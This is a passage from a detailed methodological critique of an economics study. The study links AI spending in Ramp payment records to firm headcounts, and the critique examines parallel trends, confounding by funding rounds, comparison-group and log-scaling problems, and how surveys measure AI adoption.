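They also adjust for sector, using the broad categories of the standard North American industry classification. Suppose that three quarters of a cohort are information firms and the rest are construction firms, and that later adopters grew 8 percent in information and 2 percent in construction. The cohort's benchmark should then be 6.5 percent (three quarters of 8 plus one quarter of 2), even if most of the later adopters are construction firms. They use a "doubly robust" version of the method, which predicts growth from sector and also reweights the later adopters to match the cohort's mix of sectors. Only one of these two adjustments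 has to be right for the method to work.

They adjust for nothing else. Kharazian and colleagues explain that in earlier versions, controlling for growth and other firm characteristics did little to bring adopters and later adopters closer together before adoption. That is a reasonable test of a control for past growth, but a poor one for events around the time of adoption, such as raising money, which would hardly affect headcount in the preceding year. The economists know which firms have venture capital backing, so they could at least have compared backed firms with each other.

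### The parallel-trends assumption

The comparison measures the effect of AI only if adopters would otherwise have grown like the later adopters in their intensity group, after accounting for sector. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't test it directly, because they can't observe the adopters without AI, but they can check whether the two groups grew alike before adoption.

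Kharazian and colleagues made this check for each of the 11 months from event month −12 to event month −2. They set the difference between adopters and comparison firms to zero in month −1 and estimated how far it was from zero in each earlier month. A month counts as a pre-period flag if the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. For total headcount they found:

| Comparison group | Flags for low-intensity adopters | Flags for high-intensity adopters |
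|---|---|---|
| Later adopters | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Never-adopters | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

These results strongly support the decision not to rely on never-adopters. But the perfect score was for the low-intensity group, where the economists found no effect on headcount. The high-intensity group, the source of the 10.2 percent estimate, scored lower, and the economists acknowledge that its diagnostics are "less clean".

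Three of the 11 checks were flagged. If the checks were independent, three or more flags would appear by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time. But the checks involve many of the same firms and all measure from month −1, so an unusual headcount in that month would shift all 11 estimates together. This makes chance a more plausible explanation than it would be if the checks were independent.

A count of flags also leaves out their direction and size. If high-intensity adopters were smaller relative to later adopters in the flagged months than in month −1, they were already pulling ahead, and some of the later growth may continue that trend. A lead that grew by 3 percent in the year before adoption and kept growing at that pace would reach about 6 percent after two years even if AI had no effect. If they were relatively larger in the flagged months, their relative headcount dipped just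 before adoption, and part of the later growth may be a recovery. The paper plots the monthly estimates, but a table of them would help, as would a calculation of how much continued drift would erase the result.

Kharazian and colleagues also plot the average headcounts of adopters and later adopters, which follow each other closely before adoption. The chart is weak evidence about high-intensity adopters because it pools them with low-intensity adopters. The low-intensity firms are more than twice as numerous and about seven times as large on average, so the adopters' average mostly reflects them.

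A month can also go unflagged because its estimate is imprecise. High-intensity adopters had been growing faster than low-intensity ones, yet fewer of their months are flagged in the comparison with the same never-adopters, probably in part because there are fewer high-intensity adopters. The main high-intensity estimate has a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.022 log points. If a monthly estimate before adoption were equally uncertain, the check would not flag a gap of up to about 4 percent.

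Even a perfect score would cover only the months before adoption, so it could not rule out something that began to affect adopters, but not firms that adopted later, around the time the adopters started buying AI.

### A funding round or a new contract

Suppose Firm J has had 20 employees for a year. It raises money from investors in February 2024, starts paying for AI in March, and has 30 employees by February 2025. Firm K is in the same sector and also has 20 employees, but it raises money and buys AI a year later. By February 2025 it has 21 employees. Firm J then has 43 percent more employees than Firm K, and the comparison counts that difference as the effect of AI, even if AI had nothing to do with Firm J's hiring. Firm K may grow just as fast in the year after it raises money, but by then it has adopted AI and is no longer a comparison firm.

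As an objection to the study, this argument has four premises:

1. Some events, such as a funding round or a large new contract, lead firms both to start paying for AI and to hire.
2. Adopters tend to have these events shortly before they adopt, while later adopters have not had theirs yet.
3. Most of the hiring comes after adoption, so headcount looks normal beforehand.
4. The comparison does not adjust for these events.

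If all four are true, adopters will outgrow later adopters even if AI has no effect.

The economists control only for sector, not for funding. Indirect evidence links funding to both AI use and hiring. About a third of adopters have venture capital backing, and Big Technology points out that such companies have "an imperative to grow". Kharazian writes that venture-backed companies of any kind are more likely to use AI and to use it intensely.

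The objection's premise about timing has the least support. It requires funding rounds or contracts to have come close to adoption, and the paper does not compare those dates. A company that raised money in 2019 and adopted AI in 2024 has venture backing, but its funding round would not explain a burst of hiring in 2025. The delay in hiring is easier to believe, since recruiting takes time. The economists found that growth became visible 6 to 12 months after adoption. They attribute the delay to firms learning how to use AI, but a firm spending new money on staff could show the same delay.

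Growth can also cause adoption directly. Suppose a ten-person firm pays $80 a month for four chatbot seats, which is below the study's minimum. It wins new business, hires an eleventh person and buys a fifth seat, which brings its spending to $100. If it keeps all five seats for three months, the economists record an adoption in the month of the hire. At $10 per employee, the firm may well be in the high-intensity group. Any further hires to handle the new business would look like an effect of AI.

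In response to the general complaint that adopters were already growing, Kharazian told HCAMag that even among firms "growing at similar rates", growth accelerates after adoption relative to firms that have not adopted yet. He also told Fortune that many of the firms had been growing fast and then grew even faster. Apart from the three flags, this is a good answer to the claim that adopters were just steady fast growers. It does not answer the objection about funding, because a funding round would also make growth accelerate.

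The economists also report that the firms using AI most intensively had the largest gains, which they say strengthens their interpretation. But a firm that has just raised money can afford both to hire more people and to spend more on AI per employee, so the same pattern would appear if funding explained the gains.

Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the ADP payroll study, responded that adopters may grow by taking market share from non-adopters, according to Fortune. He was warning against reading the result as good news for the whole economy, but this shift can also inflate the estimated effect of adoption by shrinking the firms used for comparison. Suppose two rivals each have 50 employees. One adopts AI and grows to 53 by winning customers from the other, which will adopt later and shrinks to 47. The estimated effect is 12.8 percent, though the adopter grew by only 6 percent and total employment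 did not change.

In *What is really happening to jobs?*, three researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, including a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, call the 10 percent result "an effect" but do not discuss whether AI caused it.

Researchers with similar data have been more cautious about their own results. The payroll company Gusto compared small businesses that had adopted AI with others that knew about it but had not adopted it, and warned that early adopters "may differ in ways we can't observe", according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). In their Danish study, Bonin and colleagues say they do not claim to find causal effects, because a firm's overall strategy probably determines both its use of AI and its employment. That reasoning also applies to firms that use Ramp.

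### Choosing comparison firms by what they do later

The economists can use a firm as a comparison in 2024 only if they know that it adopted AI later, say in 2025, and how much it then spent per employee. What happens to the firm between 2024 and its adoption can therefore affect whether it is in the comparison group.

If firms tend to adopt AI when business picks up, then in 2024 the later adopters will mostly be firms whose business has not picked up yet. Their growth that year is a poor guide to how fast adopters would have grown in a good year without AI.

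The intensity groups create a further problem. Suppose two firms have 20 employees each in early 2024, and each spends $200 a month on AI when it adopts in mid-2025:

| | Shrinking firm | Growing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount in early 2024 | 20 | 20 |
| Headcount in the month before adoption | 16 | 40 |
| Monthly AI spending | $200 | $200 |
| AI intensity | $12.50 | $5.00 |
| Group, if the cut-off is about $8 | High | Low |

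The shrinking firm becomes a comparison for high-intensity adopters, and the growing firm becomes a comparison for low-intensity ones. This makes high-intensity adopters look better than they should and low-intensity adopters look worse, which would exaggerate the contrast the study reports. Unlike the bias from errors in baseline headcount, this bias can occur even if Revelio Labs' data are correct.

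The problem would disappear if AI spending rose in proportion to headcount, because the growing firm would double its spending and keep the same intensity. Spending does not seem to follow this pattern across firms, since low-intensity adopters are much larger but appear to spend less on AI in total.

This bias is inferred from the published rules, and its size is unknown. The economists could test for it by dividing each firm's AI spending by its headcount on the same early date, such as December 2022, so later growth couldn't change a firm's group. They could also compare high-intensity adopters with all later adopters of similar size, whatever their later intensity.

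The method also assumes that later adopters do not change their hiring in anticipation of AI. A firm that plans to buy AI tools in the spring might leave jobs unfilled over the winter to see how many people it still needs. Its headcount would then be too low for a fair comparison, and AI would appear to have increased headcount at earlier adopters more than it did.

### The comparison group runs out

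The last possible adoption month is December 2025, so the only later adopters left to compare against in November 2025 are firms that adopted in December. From December on, no later adopters remain.

This limits how long the economists can follow each cohort. Event month 24 for a firm that adopted in November 2023 is November 2025, the last month with anyone to compare it with. For a firm that adopted in December 2023, event month 24 comes too late. The same arithmetic gives a latest adoption month for every event month:

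| Event month | Latest adoption month that can contribute |
|---|---|
| 0 | November 2025 |
| 6 | May 2025 |
| 12 | November 2024 |
| 18 | May 2024 |
| 24 | November 2023 |

Estimates for event month 24 come only from firms that adopted within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They don't show how firms that first bought the much more capable tools of 2025 will look two years after adoption.

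The number of comparison firms also shrinks. If the 1,664 high-intensity adopters had started at an even pace over about three years, roughly 45 would have adopted each month. The actual number for December 2025 is not public and may be higher because adoption was spreading. But the economists have to divide those firms among sectors, so some sectors could have only a few comparison firms or none.

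The firms that have not yet adopted AI may also be unusual. Bonin and colleagues argue that by 2025 AI use was so common in Denmark that firms still without it were "no longer a credible comparison group". A US firm that first pays for AI in December 2025 may resemble a never-adopter more than it resembles a firm that started in 2023, which would bring back the problem the economists were trying to avoid.

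The pre-period check provides little support for the later estimates because it uses a different set of comparison firms. For the November 2023 cohort, the check compares adopters with every firm in their intensity group that adopted from December 2023 on. The estimate for event month 24 compares them only with firms that adopted in December 2025. Adopters could match the larger group well in the check and still be poorly matched to the December 2025 adopters.

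A change in which cohorts are included in the average can also look like a change in the effect of AI. Suppose firms that adopted in 2023 are 10 percent ahead of their comparison firms at both month 6 and month 24, and an equal number that adopted in 2025 are level with theirs at month 6. The average lead is 5 percent at month 6 and 10 percent at month 24, because only the 2023 adopters have data for month 24. The effect seems to have doubled, although it didn't change at any firm. The economists could rule this out by plotting results only for cohorts they can follow for the full 24 months.

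### Better evidence of cause

Some improvements would need only data that the two companies already have or could buy. The economists could add the dates of funding rounds and leave out firms that raised money within six months of adoption. If the remaining high-intensity adopters still grew by about 10 percent more than later adopters, the funding explanation would be much weaker. New contracts are harder to find in the data, but Ramp could check whether firms' other spending, such as travel and advertising, jumped in the month they adopted AI.

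Researchers could also repeat the analysis with a purchase that should not cause growth, such as design software or office furniture. Ramp's line items would let them date each firm's first three-month run of spending on it. If headcount also rose by 10 percent after those purchases, the AI result would probably reflect firms buying things when they expand.

The Danish approach would provide another check. Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's growth trend from its employment in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm later departed from it. This removes steady differences in growth between firms, but it can mislead if firms that grew unusually fast in those years were going to slow down anyway. It does not solve the funding problem either, since new funding would also make a firm depart from its earlier trend.

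Stronger designs use something that affects whether or when a firm adopts AI but is otherwise unrelated to its hiring. Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's contract reviews in this way. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Hampole and coauthors that used firms' historical links to universities. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, matches European firms with comparable US firms to isolate the effect of exposure to AI. *Large language models small labor market effects* links Danish surveys of AI use to official labor records and uses differences in employers' chatbot policies. It rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent after two years, including at workplaces that had invested substantially in AI.

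The most convincing design would be an experiment in which Ramp offers a large discount on AI to a random half of the customers that do not yet pay for it. Random assignment would make funding rounds and new contracts equally common in both halves. Suppose 40 percent of the firms with the offer adopt AI and 20 percent of the others do, and headcount grows 1 percentage point more in the group with the offer. The offer led an extra 20 percent of firms to adopt, so the effect on those firms is about 1 divided by 0.2, or 5 percentage points. This assumes that the discount affects hiring only by getting firms to use AI, and not by saving them money.

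Such an experiment would have to be large because small firms' growth varies so much. If annual growth rates typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, Ramp would need about 20,000 firms for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference. Ramp may have enough firms, since its AI Index covers more than 85,000 businesses, and about 43 percent of them were not paying for AI in October 2026.

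## What the linked records showed about headcount and entry-level jobs

High-intensity adopters had more staff after adoption than the later adopters in their group, while low-intensity adopters had about the same number. Kharazian and colleagues give the differences in log points, averaged over event months 0 to 24, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Staff | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
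|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | 0.097 (0.022) | −0.006 (0.016) |
| Entry-level | 0.113 (0.030) | −0.017 (0.018) |
| Non-entry | 0.074 (0.023) | 0.004 (0.016) |
| Managers and above | 0.065 (0.020) | 0.010 (0.015) |

To convert 0.097 log points to a percentage, raise e (about 2.718) to that power and subtract one:

e^0.097 = 1.102

1.102 − 1 = 0.102, or 10.2 percent

The average high-intensity adopter had 26.7 employees before adoption, so the headline result of an extra 10.2 percent amounts to about 2.7 people per firm. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.5 to 15.0 percent, or from about one and a half people to four. For entry-level staff, the estimate of 0.113 converts to 12.0 percent, which is a little over one person at a firm with the group's average of 9.9 entry-level employees.

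For low-intensity adopters, the interval for total headcount runs from −3.7 to 2.6 percent. At the group's average of 193 employees, that is a range from a loss of about seven jobs to a gain of about five. The records can't show that AI had no effect at these firms, but they rule out a gain near 10 percent.

The 10.2 percent rise in headcount covers all staff, although HCAMag describes it as a rise in white-collar headcount. Revelio Labs gives extra weight to manual workers, who often lack online profiles.

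### What "10.2 percent over two years" means

Fortune reported that the heaviest spenders expanded their staff by 10 percent over two years. That is the natural way to read the figure, but it is wrong in two ways. First, 10.2 percent is the adopters' lead over the comparison firms. If the comparison firms grew by 10 percent in the same period, adopters with that lead grew by 21 percent. Second, it is the average lead across all the months from adoption to month 24, and the lead at the end was much larger:

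| Event month | Estimate (log points) | Percent | Extra people at a 26.7-person firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7 | 5.5 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9 | 8.5 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1 | 15.3 |

The overall average is so much lower than the later estimates because many more firms contribute to the early months. Suppose the economists had only three of these monthly estimates, with 100 firms observed at month 3, 50 at month 12 and 10 at month 24:

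| Event month | Estimate | Firms | Estimate × firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.020 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 50 | 9.40 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 10 | 4.52 |
| Total | | 160 | 15.92 |

Dividing 15.92 by 160 gives 0.0995 log points, or 10.5 percent. Weighting the three months equally would give an average of 0.22 log points, or 24.6 percent.

The real data also seem to be weighted toward the early months. The economists give figures for only six of the 25 months, but if the others lie on straight lines between them, an equally weighted average would be about 0.19 log points, or 21 percent, which is about twice the published estimate of 10.2 percent. The published estimate therefore mostly describes firms that had adopted AI fairly recently.

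Another weighting choice probably raises the estimate. The economists report a "simple" average. *Getting Started with the did Package*, the manual for software that runs Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, warns that this average gives too much weight to early adopters because they contribute more months. It recommends averaging each cohort over time first and then averaging the cohorts, weighted by size, so that every firm counts once. In its simulated example, where the effect grows over time, the simple average is 1.66 and the cohort-first average is 1.49. The estimated lead of high-intensity adopters also grows over time, so a cohort-first average would probably be below 10.2 percent, but the economists do not report one.

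The estimates for the last months are the least certain. Only firms that adopted AI by November 2023 contribute to the month 24 estimate, and the economists can compare each of them only with firms that adopted more than two years later. They plot the confidence intervals, which they say are wider in these months, but don't give the standard errors.

The 57 percent estimate is also hard to believe as an effect of AI alone. It would mean that the average adopter had 42 employees instead of 27. Unless output per employee fell, the firm's total output would also be at least 57 percent higher, which is a lot to expect from software that initially cost about $34 per employee per month.

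### Junior staff and managers

The entry-level share of the workforce at high-intensity adopters rose by 1.15 percentage points relative to later adopters (standard error 0.58), and the share of managers and above fell by 1.52 points (0.62). At a firm that has grown from 27 people to 29, 1.15 points is about a third of one person.

In his letter for Ramp, Kharazian says he believes these firms are choosing people who know how to use AI, and that recent graduates are a natural place to look. The study doesn't measure anyone's AI skills, and there is a simpler explanation. A small firm that expands already has its founders and department heads, so most new hires will work under them, and the entry-level share would rise regardless of what caused the growth.

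The result is also statistically borderline. Every employee is either entry-level or non-entry, so a rise in one share means a fall in the other. But the entry-level estimate is significant at the 5 percent level, while the non-entry estimate of −1.14 points has a slightly larger standard error and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Low-intensity adopters, who make up 70 percent of all adopters, showed the opposite pattern. Their entry-level share fell by 0.52 percentage points (0.26), about one job at a firm of 193, and their share of managers and above rose by 0.66 points (0.27). Their share of customer service workers also fell, while their shares of scientists and people with bachelor's degrees rose. Of the 16 share estimates for this group, six are significant at the 5 percent level, compared with two of 16 for high-intensity adopters. Chance alone would produce about one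 significant estimate in each group.

The statement that low-intensity adopters saw no significant change therefore applies only to their headcount, because the makeup of their workforce did change. Raymond and Dillon found a similar shift at the much larger firms they studied, where demand moved from entry-level coding work toward experienced workers with advanced degrees.

### Growth by job category

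At high-intensity adopters, headcount rose in most kinds of work:

| Job category | Estimate (standard error) | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.098 (0.027) | 10.3 |
| Administration | 0.075 (0.021) | 7.8 |
| Engineering | 0.070 (0.031) | 7.3 |
| Customer service | 0.061 (0.025) | 6.3 |
| Marketing | 0.055 (0.029) | 5.7 |
| Science | 0.054 (0.017) | 5.6 |
| Finance | 0.045 (0.024) | 4.6 |
| Operations | 0.022 (0.021) | 2.2 |

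The estimates for marketing and finance are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the one for operations is not significant. Entry-level engineering headcount, part of the engineering category, rose 6.3 percent. At low-intensity adopters, none of the eight categories changed significantly at the 5 percent level. Kharazian and colleagues see no strong link between how exposed a job seems to AI and whether its headcount rose or fell.

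These percentages seem inconsistent with the 10.2 percent rise in total headcount, because only sales grew by that much. If the eight categories cover nearly everyone at a firm, it isn't possible for almost all of them to have grown more slowly than the firm.

The likely reason is the formula for the categories, log(1 + headcount), which understates growth in small groups. Suppose that every category at a firm grows by exactly 10 percent:

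| People in the category | Actual growth | Growth according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | 10 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 5 to 5.5 | 10 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 2 to 2.2 | 10 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 1 to 1.1 | 10 percent | 5.0 percent |

A category can therefore rank low in the results just because most firms have few people in it.

Zeros cause a worse problem because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. When a firm hires its first customer-service agent, the formula still gives a change of log(2) − log(1) = 0.693, which adds about as much to the average as eight firms each going from 10 agents to 11.

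Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that the result also depends on the unit of measurement. If the economists counted tenths of a worker instead of whole workers, the first hire would count as log(11), or 2.40. Changing the unit changes the estimate by roughly the logarithm of the scaling factor times the change in the share of firms with anyone in the category. If adopting AI raised the share of firms with any customer-service staff by 2 percentage points, counting in tenths would add about 0.046 to the published estimate of 0.061.

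Chen and Roth reran analyses from published economics papers that used a similar formula. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than its original size. They suggest either comparing average numbers of workers directly and expressing the difference as a percentage, or estimating separately whether a firm has any such workers and how many it has. Kharazian and colleagues do neither. The 10.2 percent estimate does not have this scaling problem, because total headcount in the sample is never below five.

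### Growth by sector

The economists also ran the comparison separately in six groups of sectors. For high-intensity adopters, they found:

| Sector group | Estimate (standard error) | 95 percent interval, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.126 (0.058) | 1 to 27 |
| Professional and technical services | 0.069 (0.049) | −3 to 18 |
| Finance and insurance | −0.030 (0.080) | −17 to 14 |
| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.005 (0.044) | −9 to 8 |
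| Health, education and public services | 0.052 (0.144) | −21 to 40 |
| Consumer, administrative, real estate and other services | −0.012 (0.041) | −9 to 7 |

Only the estimate for Information, 13.4 percent, is significant. None of the estimates for low-intensity adopters is significant. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that AI makes software cheaper to produce, so it becomes worthwhile to expand the whole company and not just its engineering team. But many of the startups that buy AI to resell are probably also in this sector, and they would need more staff as their sales grew.

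Of the other five groups, industrial and consumer firms probably did not see the average gain, because their intervals end below 10 percent. The estimates for finance and for health and education are too imprecise to show whether firms there did. Professional services may not differ from Information, because the gap between their estimates is 0.057 log points, with a standard error of about 0.076.

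### The comparison with never-adopters

When the economists compared adopters with never-adopters, the estimates for total headcount were larger, at 0.063 (0.011) for low-intensity adopters and 0.118 (0.015) for high-intensity ones, or gains of 6.5 and 12.6 percent. The economists discount these estimates because adopters were already growing faster than never-adopters before buying AI.

The entry-level result is more robust. High-intensity adopters gained 0.109 log points in entry-level headcount relative to never-adopters, almost the same as the 0.113 relative to later adopters, and the comparison with never-adopters has no pre-period flags. The similar estimates make it more likely that entry-level headcount grew unusually fast at these firms, whatever the reason.

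The evidence that entry-level headcount grew faster than the rest of the workforce is weaker. The entry-level estimate is 0.039 log points above the non-entry estimate when the comparison group is later adopters, but only 0.006 above it when the comparison group is never-adopters.

### Is there a learning curve?

Kharazian and colleagues think the rising monthly estimates may reflect a learning curve, in which firms spend their first 6 to 12 months finding uses for AI and fitting it into their routines, and only then expand. Some delay is plausible, given that about half of the AI adopters in Bonin and colleagues' Danish study said AI had not yet been profitable.

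But headcount would keep rising after almost any lasting increase in hiring. A firm that adds one more person per quarter than its rivals is one person ahead after three months and eight ahead after two years, even if it learns nothing. The gap between Danish adopters and non-adopters also widened steadily, but in the opposite direction, from 6 percent after two years to 11 percent by late 2025.

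A better test is whether adopters' extra growth sped up. The published estimates imply these rates:

| Event months | Extra growth per month |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.6 percent |
| 3 to 6 | 1.7 percent |
| 6 to 12 | 2.0 percent |
| 12 to 18 | 1.5 percent |
| 18 to 24 | 3.0 percent |

Growth picks up after the first three months and then stays fairly steady for a year. It speeds up again only in the last six months, where the estimates are weakest. The slow start could equally reflect learning or the time it takes to advertise jobs, interview candidates and wait for them to start.

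Hiring after a funding round would produce a similar delay. *Is AI taking software jobs or should we blame the Fed*, an interview with the MIT doctoral student Hong-Yi TuYe, describes data that could help distinguish the effect of funding from that of learning. TuYe matched Revelio Labs headcounts for more than 3,000 startups to the dates of their funding rounds, then measured how quickly they added staff in the following quarters. If headcount at high-intensity adopters follows the same path as at startups after a funding round, funding could explain the delay without learning.

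The changing mix of firms may also steepen the curve. An early version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018) includes an example in which the effect shrinks over time in every cohort but the average rises, because the cohorts with the largest effects are the last ones left. The mix is unlikely to explain the whole curve in the Ramp data. The average lead in month 0 is almost zero, so if the 2023 adopters had been far ahead from the start, other cohorts would have had to be behind. But the changing mix could explain much of the rise between months 12 and 24, as the later cohorts drop out.

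A firm that adopted AI in late 2023 also had much better tools by months 18 to 24, which fell in 2025, and Kharazian says high-intensity adopters' spending rose after the first three months. The economists could separate the effect of learning from that of better tools by comparing 2023 and 2024 adopters the same number of months after adoption. Both groups should start slowly if firms need a year to learn, but the 2024 adopters should grow sooner if better tools drive the growth.

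### Is there a minimum threshold?

Kharazian and colleagues also see evidence that firms don't grow below a minimum level of AI spending, but a straight line fits their estimates equally well. High-intensity adopters spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month and grew by 0.097 log points. If growth were proportional to spending, low-intensity adopters, who spent $2.78, would grow by 0.008 log points, or 0.8 percent. That is well inside the confidence interval for low-intensity adopters, −3.7 to 2.6 percent, which is too wide for the study to have detected an effect that small.

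The estimates are evidence against the idea that the first few dollars of AI spending per employee produce most of the gain. If they did, low-intensity adopters should have gained several percent, which is more than their interval allows. The two groups of firms also differ in size, which could explain some of the contrast.

The economists add that a few months of experimental spending doesn't seem to be enough, but they didn't estimate the effect of short experiments. Their adoption rule excludes firms that bought AI for less than three months, and they don't separate adopters that soon stopped from those that kept paying.

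## Checking the measure against other measures of AI adoption

About 26 percent of the firms in the linked sample adopted AI. Other estimates for the end of 2025 range from 18 to 78 percent, because researchers count different kinds of use, ask different people and weight firms differently.

The lowest figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that the survey drew about 20,000 responses each time in late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, estimates that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

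Weighting by employment matters because large firms are rare but employ most workers. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 110, and only the large firm and one small one use AI. Those two are 20 percent of firms but employ 120 of the 200 workers, or 60 percent. In the US, according to Allen, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers.

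Surveys of executives give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty gives 78 percent for the US, but it weights by employment, so this is the share of workers whose firms use AI. Kharazian and colleagues quote the 78 percent as the US counterpart of the 69 percent without mentioning the weighting.

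| Source | What counts | Weighting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey of businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Each firm equally | 18% |
| Same survey | Same | Employment | 32% |
| Executives in four countries | Active use of AI | Survey weights | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Any AI | Employment | 78% |
| Same survey | Large language models only | Employment | 54% |
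| Household survey of workers | Generative AI at work | Each worker equally | 41% |
| Linked sample | $100 a month on AI for three months | Each firm equally | 26% |

The 54 percent figure is a better match for Ramp's list of products, which is mostly generative AI, but it is still well above the Census figure of 32 percent for any AI. Allen suggests several reasons. Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, and about a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to say they use AI, and Census respondents may think the question is only about substantial use.

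Much of the AI use that executives report seems to be light. In a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, and consisted mostly of subscriptions. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. These surveys can also count firms whose staff use only free chatbots, which don't appear in Ramp's records.

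### The change in the Census question

In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A retailer that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

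Growth rates that span the wording change are therefore misleading. The survey found about 7 percent of firms using AI in early 2025 and 18 percent at the end of the year, but much of that rise came from the new wording. The change also affected some industries more than others. Allen reports a jump of 7.5 points in manufacturing and 10.6 points in professional services. Those figures imply that professional-services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI before the change, and less than three times as likely after it.

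The new question may still miss some use. The main European survey asks separately about eight AI technologies. European firms were on average five times as likely to report using AI for any purpose as for production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied this pattern to the US and projected that 34 percent of firms were using AI in early 2025, twice the share the Census Bureau measured with its new question months later. They think asking about each technology may prompt firms to report uses that a single general question misses.

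### Where the linked sample falls

Among the 21,559 firms in Kharazian and colleagues' headcount analysis, the adoption rate is 26 percent, which is closer to the Census estimate of 18 percent than to the lower of the two executive survey estimates, 69 percent. However, they write that their adoption series is closer to the executive surveys' estimates than to the Census estimate. That would be true only if the series reached about 44 percent, halfway between 18 and 69. They plot the series in a chart but do not state its values in the text.

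The chart may include more firms than the headcount analysis. It shows the share of "active in-sample firms" that have adopted AI, and the test for being in the sample covers only spending and headcount. That test would not exclude firms that adopted AI too soon after joining Ramp, which the headcount analysis leaves out. But for the chart to reach 44 percent, about 6,600 of these early adopters would have to be added, more than the 5,633 adopters in the headcount analysis. If the chart does include them, the employment results leave out most of its adopters.

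The rate would also be higher if many firms that never adopted AI had stopped being active Ramp customers by the end of the panel. For the rate to reach 44 percent this way, more than half of those firms would have had to leave while every adopter stayed. Even Ramp's AI Index, which defines adoption more loosely, was only 44.8 percent in October 2025. Publishing the plotted values and the number of firms behind them would settle the question.

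Weighting by employment brings the linked sample's adoption rate even closer to the Census survey's. Multiplying each group's average headcount by its number of firms gives about 812,000 workers at adopters and 1.65 million at never-adopters. Adopters employ about 33 percent of the workers in the sample, compared with the Census figure of 32 percent. The close match is partly luck, because the sample's tilt toward technology firms raises its rate while the requirement of three months of payments lowers it.

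Comparing similar firms gives a better test. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates by sector and size for the spring of 2026:

| Firms | Census survey | Linked sample |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 53.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 43.6% |
| Retail | about 14% | 21.7% |
| 100 to 249 employees | 32% | 38.6% |
| 250 or more employees | 37% | 41–43% |

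The linked sample's adoption rate is higher in every row, but the sectors are in the same order in both sources, and larger firms adopt more in both. This agreement suggests that Ramp's payment records capture real differences between firms. It provides little evidence about whether they date adoption to the right month, which matters more for the headcount comparison.

### OpenAI's customers and Ramp's freelance buyers

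*How Organizations Use AI*, by economists at OpenAI and two universities, dates adoption from OpenAI's enterprise customer records. It does not count personal accounts, API use or other OpenAI plans. The paper compares 417 public companies that had adopted with 11,784 that had not. The 417 are a random sample of adopters, meant to protect commercially sensitive information. Adopters were larger and more valuable, and spent more intensively on research and on overheads such as sales and administration.

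They also studied 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations, each six months after adoption. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, a difference that Ramp's receipts cannot show. Heavy use could make junior staff more valuable, or it could mean that AI is becoming able to do most of their work.

OpenAI's records also show that early spending can quickly become an outdated guide to use. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew nearly fourfold at organizations that had adopted it by June. Kharazian and colleagues fix each firm's intensity group after three months, so a firm that starts with low spending and later becomes a heavy user stays in the low group. OpenAI and Ramp could also check Ramp's adoption dates by matching their customers and counting the firms that were paying OpenAI before Ramp recorded any AI spending.

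In his study of freelance spending, Stevens used Ramp's payments but grouped firms by how much of their spending went to marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr just before ChatGPT's release, instead of comparing AI adopters with non-adopters. He then followed the firms' spending on these marketplaces and on AI until the third quarter of 2025. Relative to the firms that had relied least on freelancers, those that had relied most cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points.

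Stevens's estimate of three cents of AI spending for each dollar cut applies only to that most dependent group. The estimate for the next group was 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure lies between the two. Some of the fall in freelance spending may also be unrelated to AI. Some firms that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in one quarter of 2022 probably had a large temporary project, and their spending would have fallen once it ended.

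His result is compatible with rising headcount at AI adopters, because a firm can drop freelancers and hire employees at the same time. A study of headcount alone would then overstate how much work the firm has added for people. Kharazian and colleagues could check for this by adding freelance spending to the outcomes they track in the linked sample, since Ramp already has the data.

### The job-postings study

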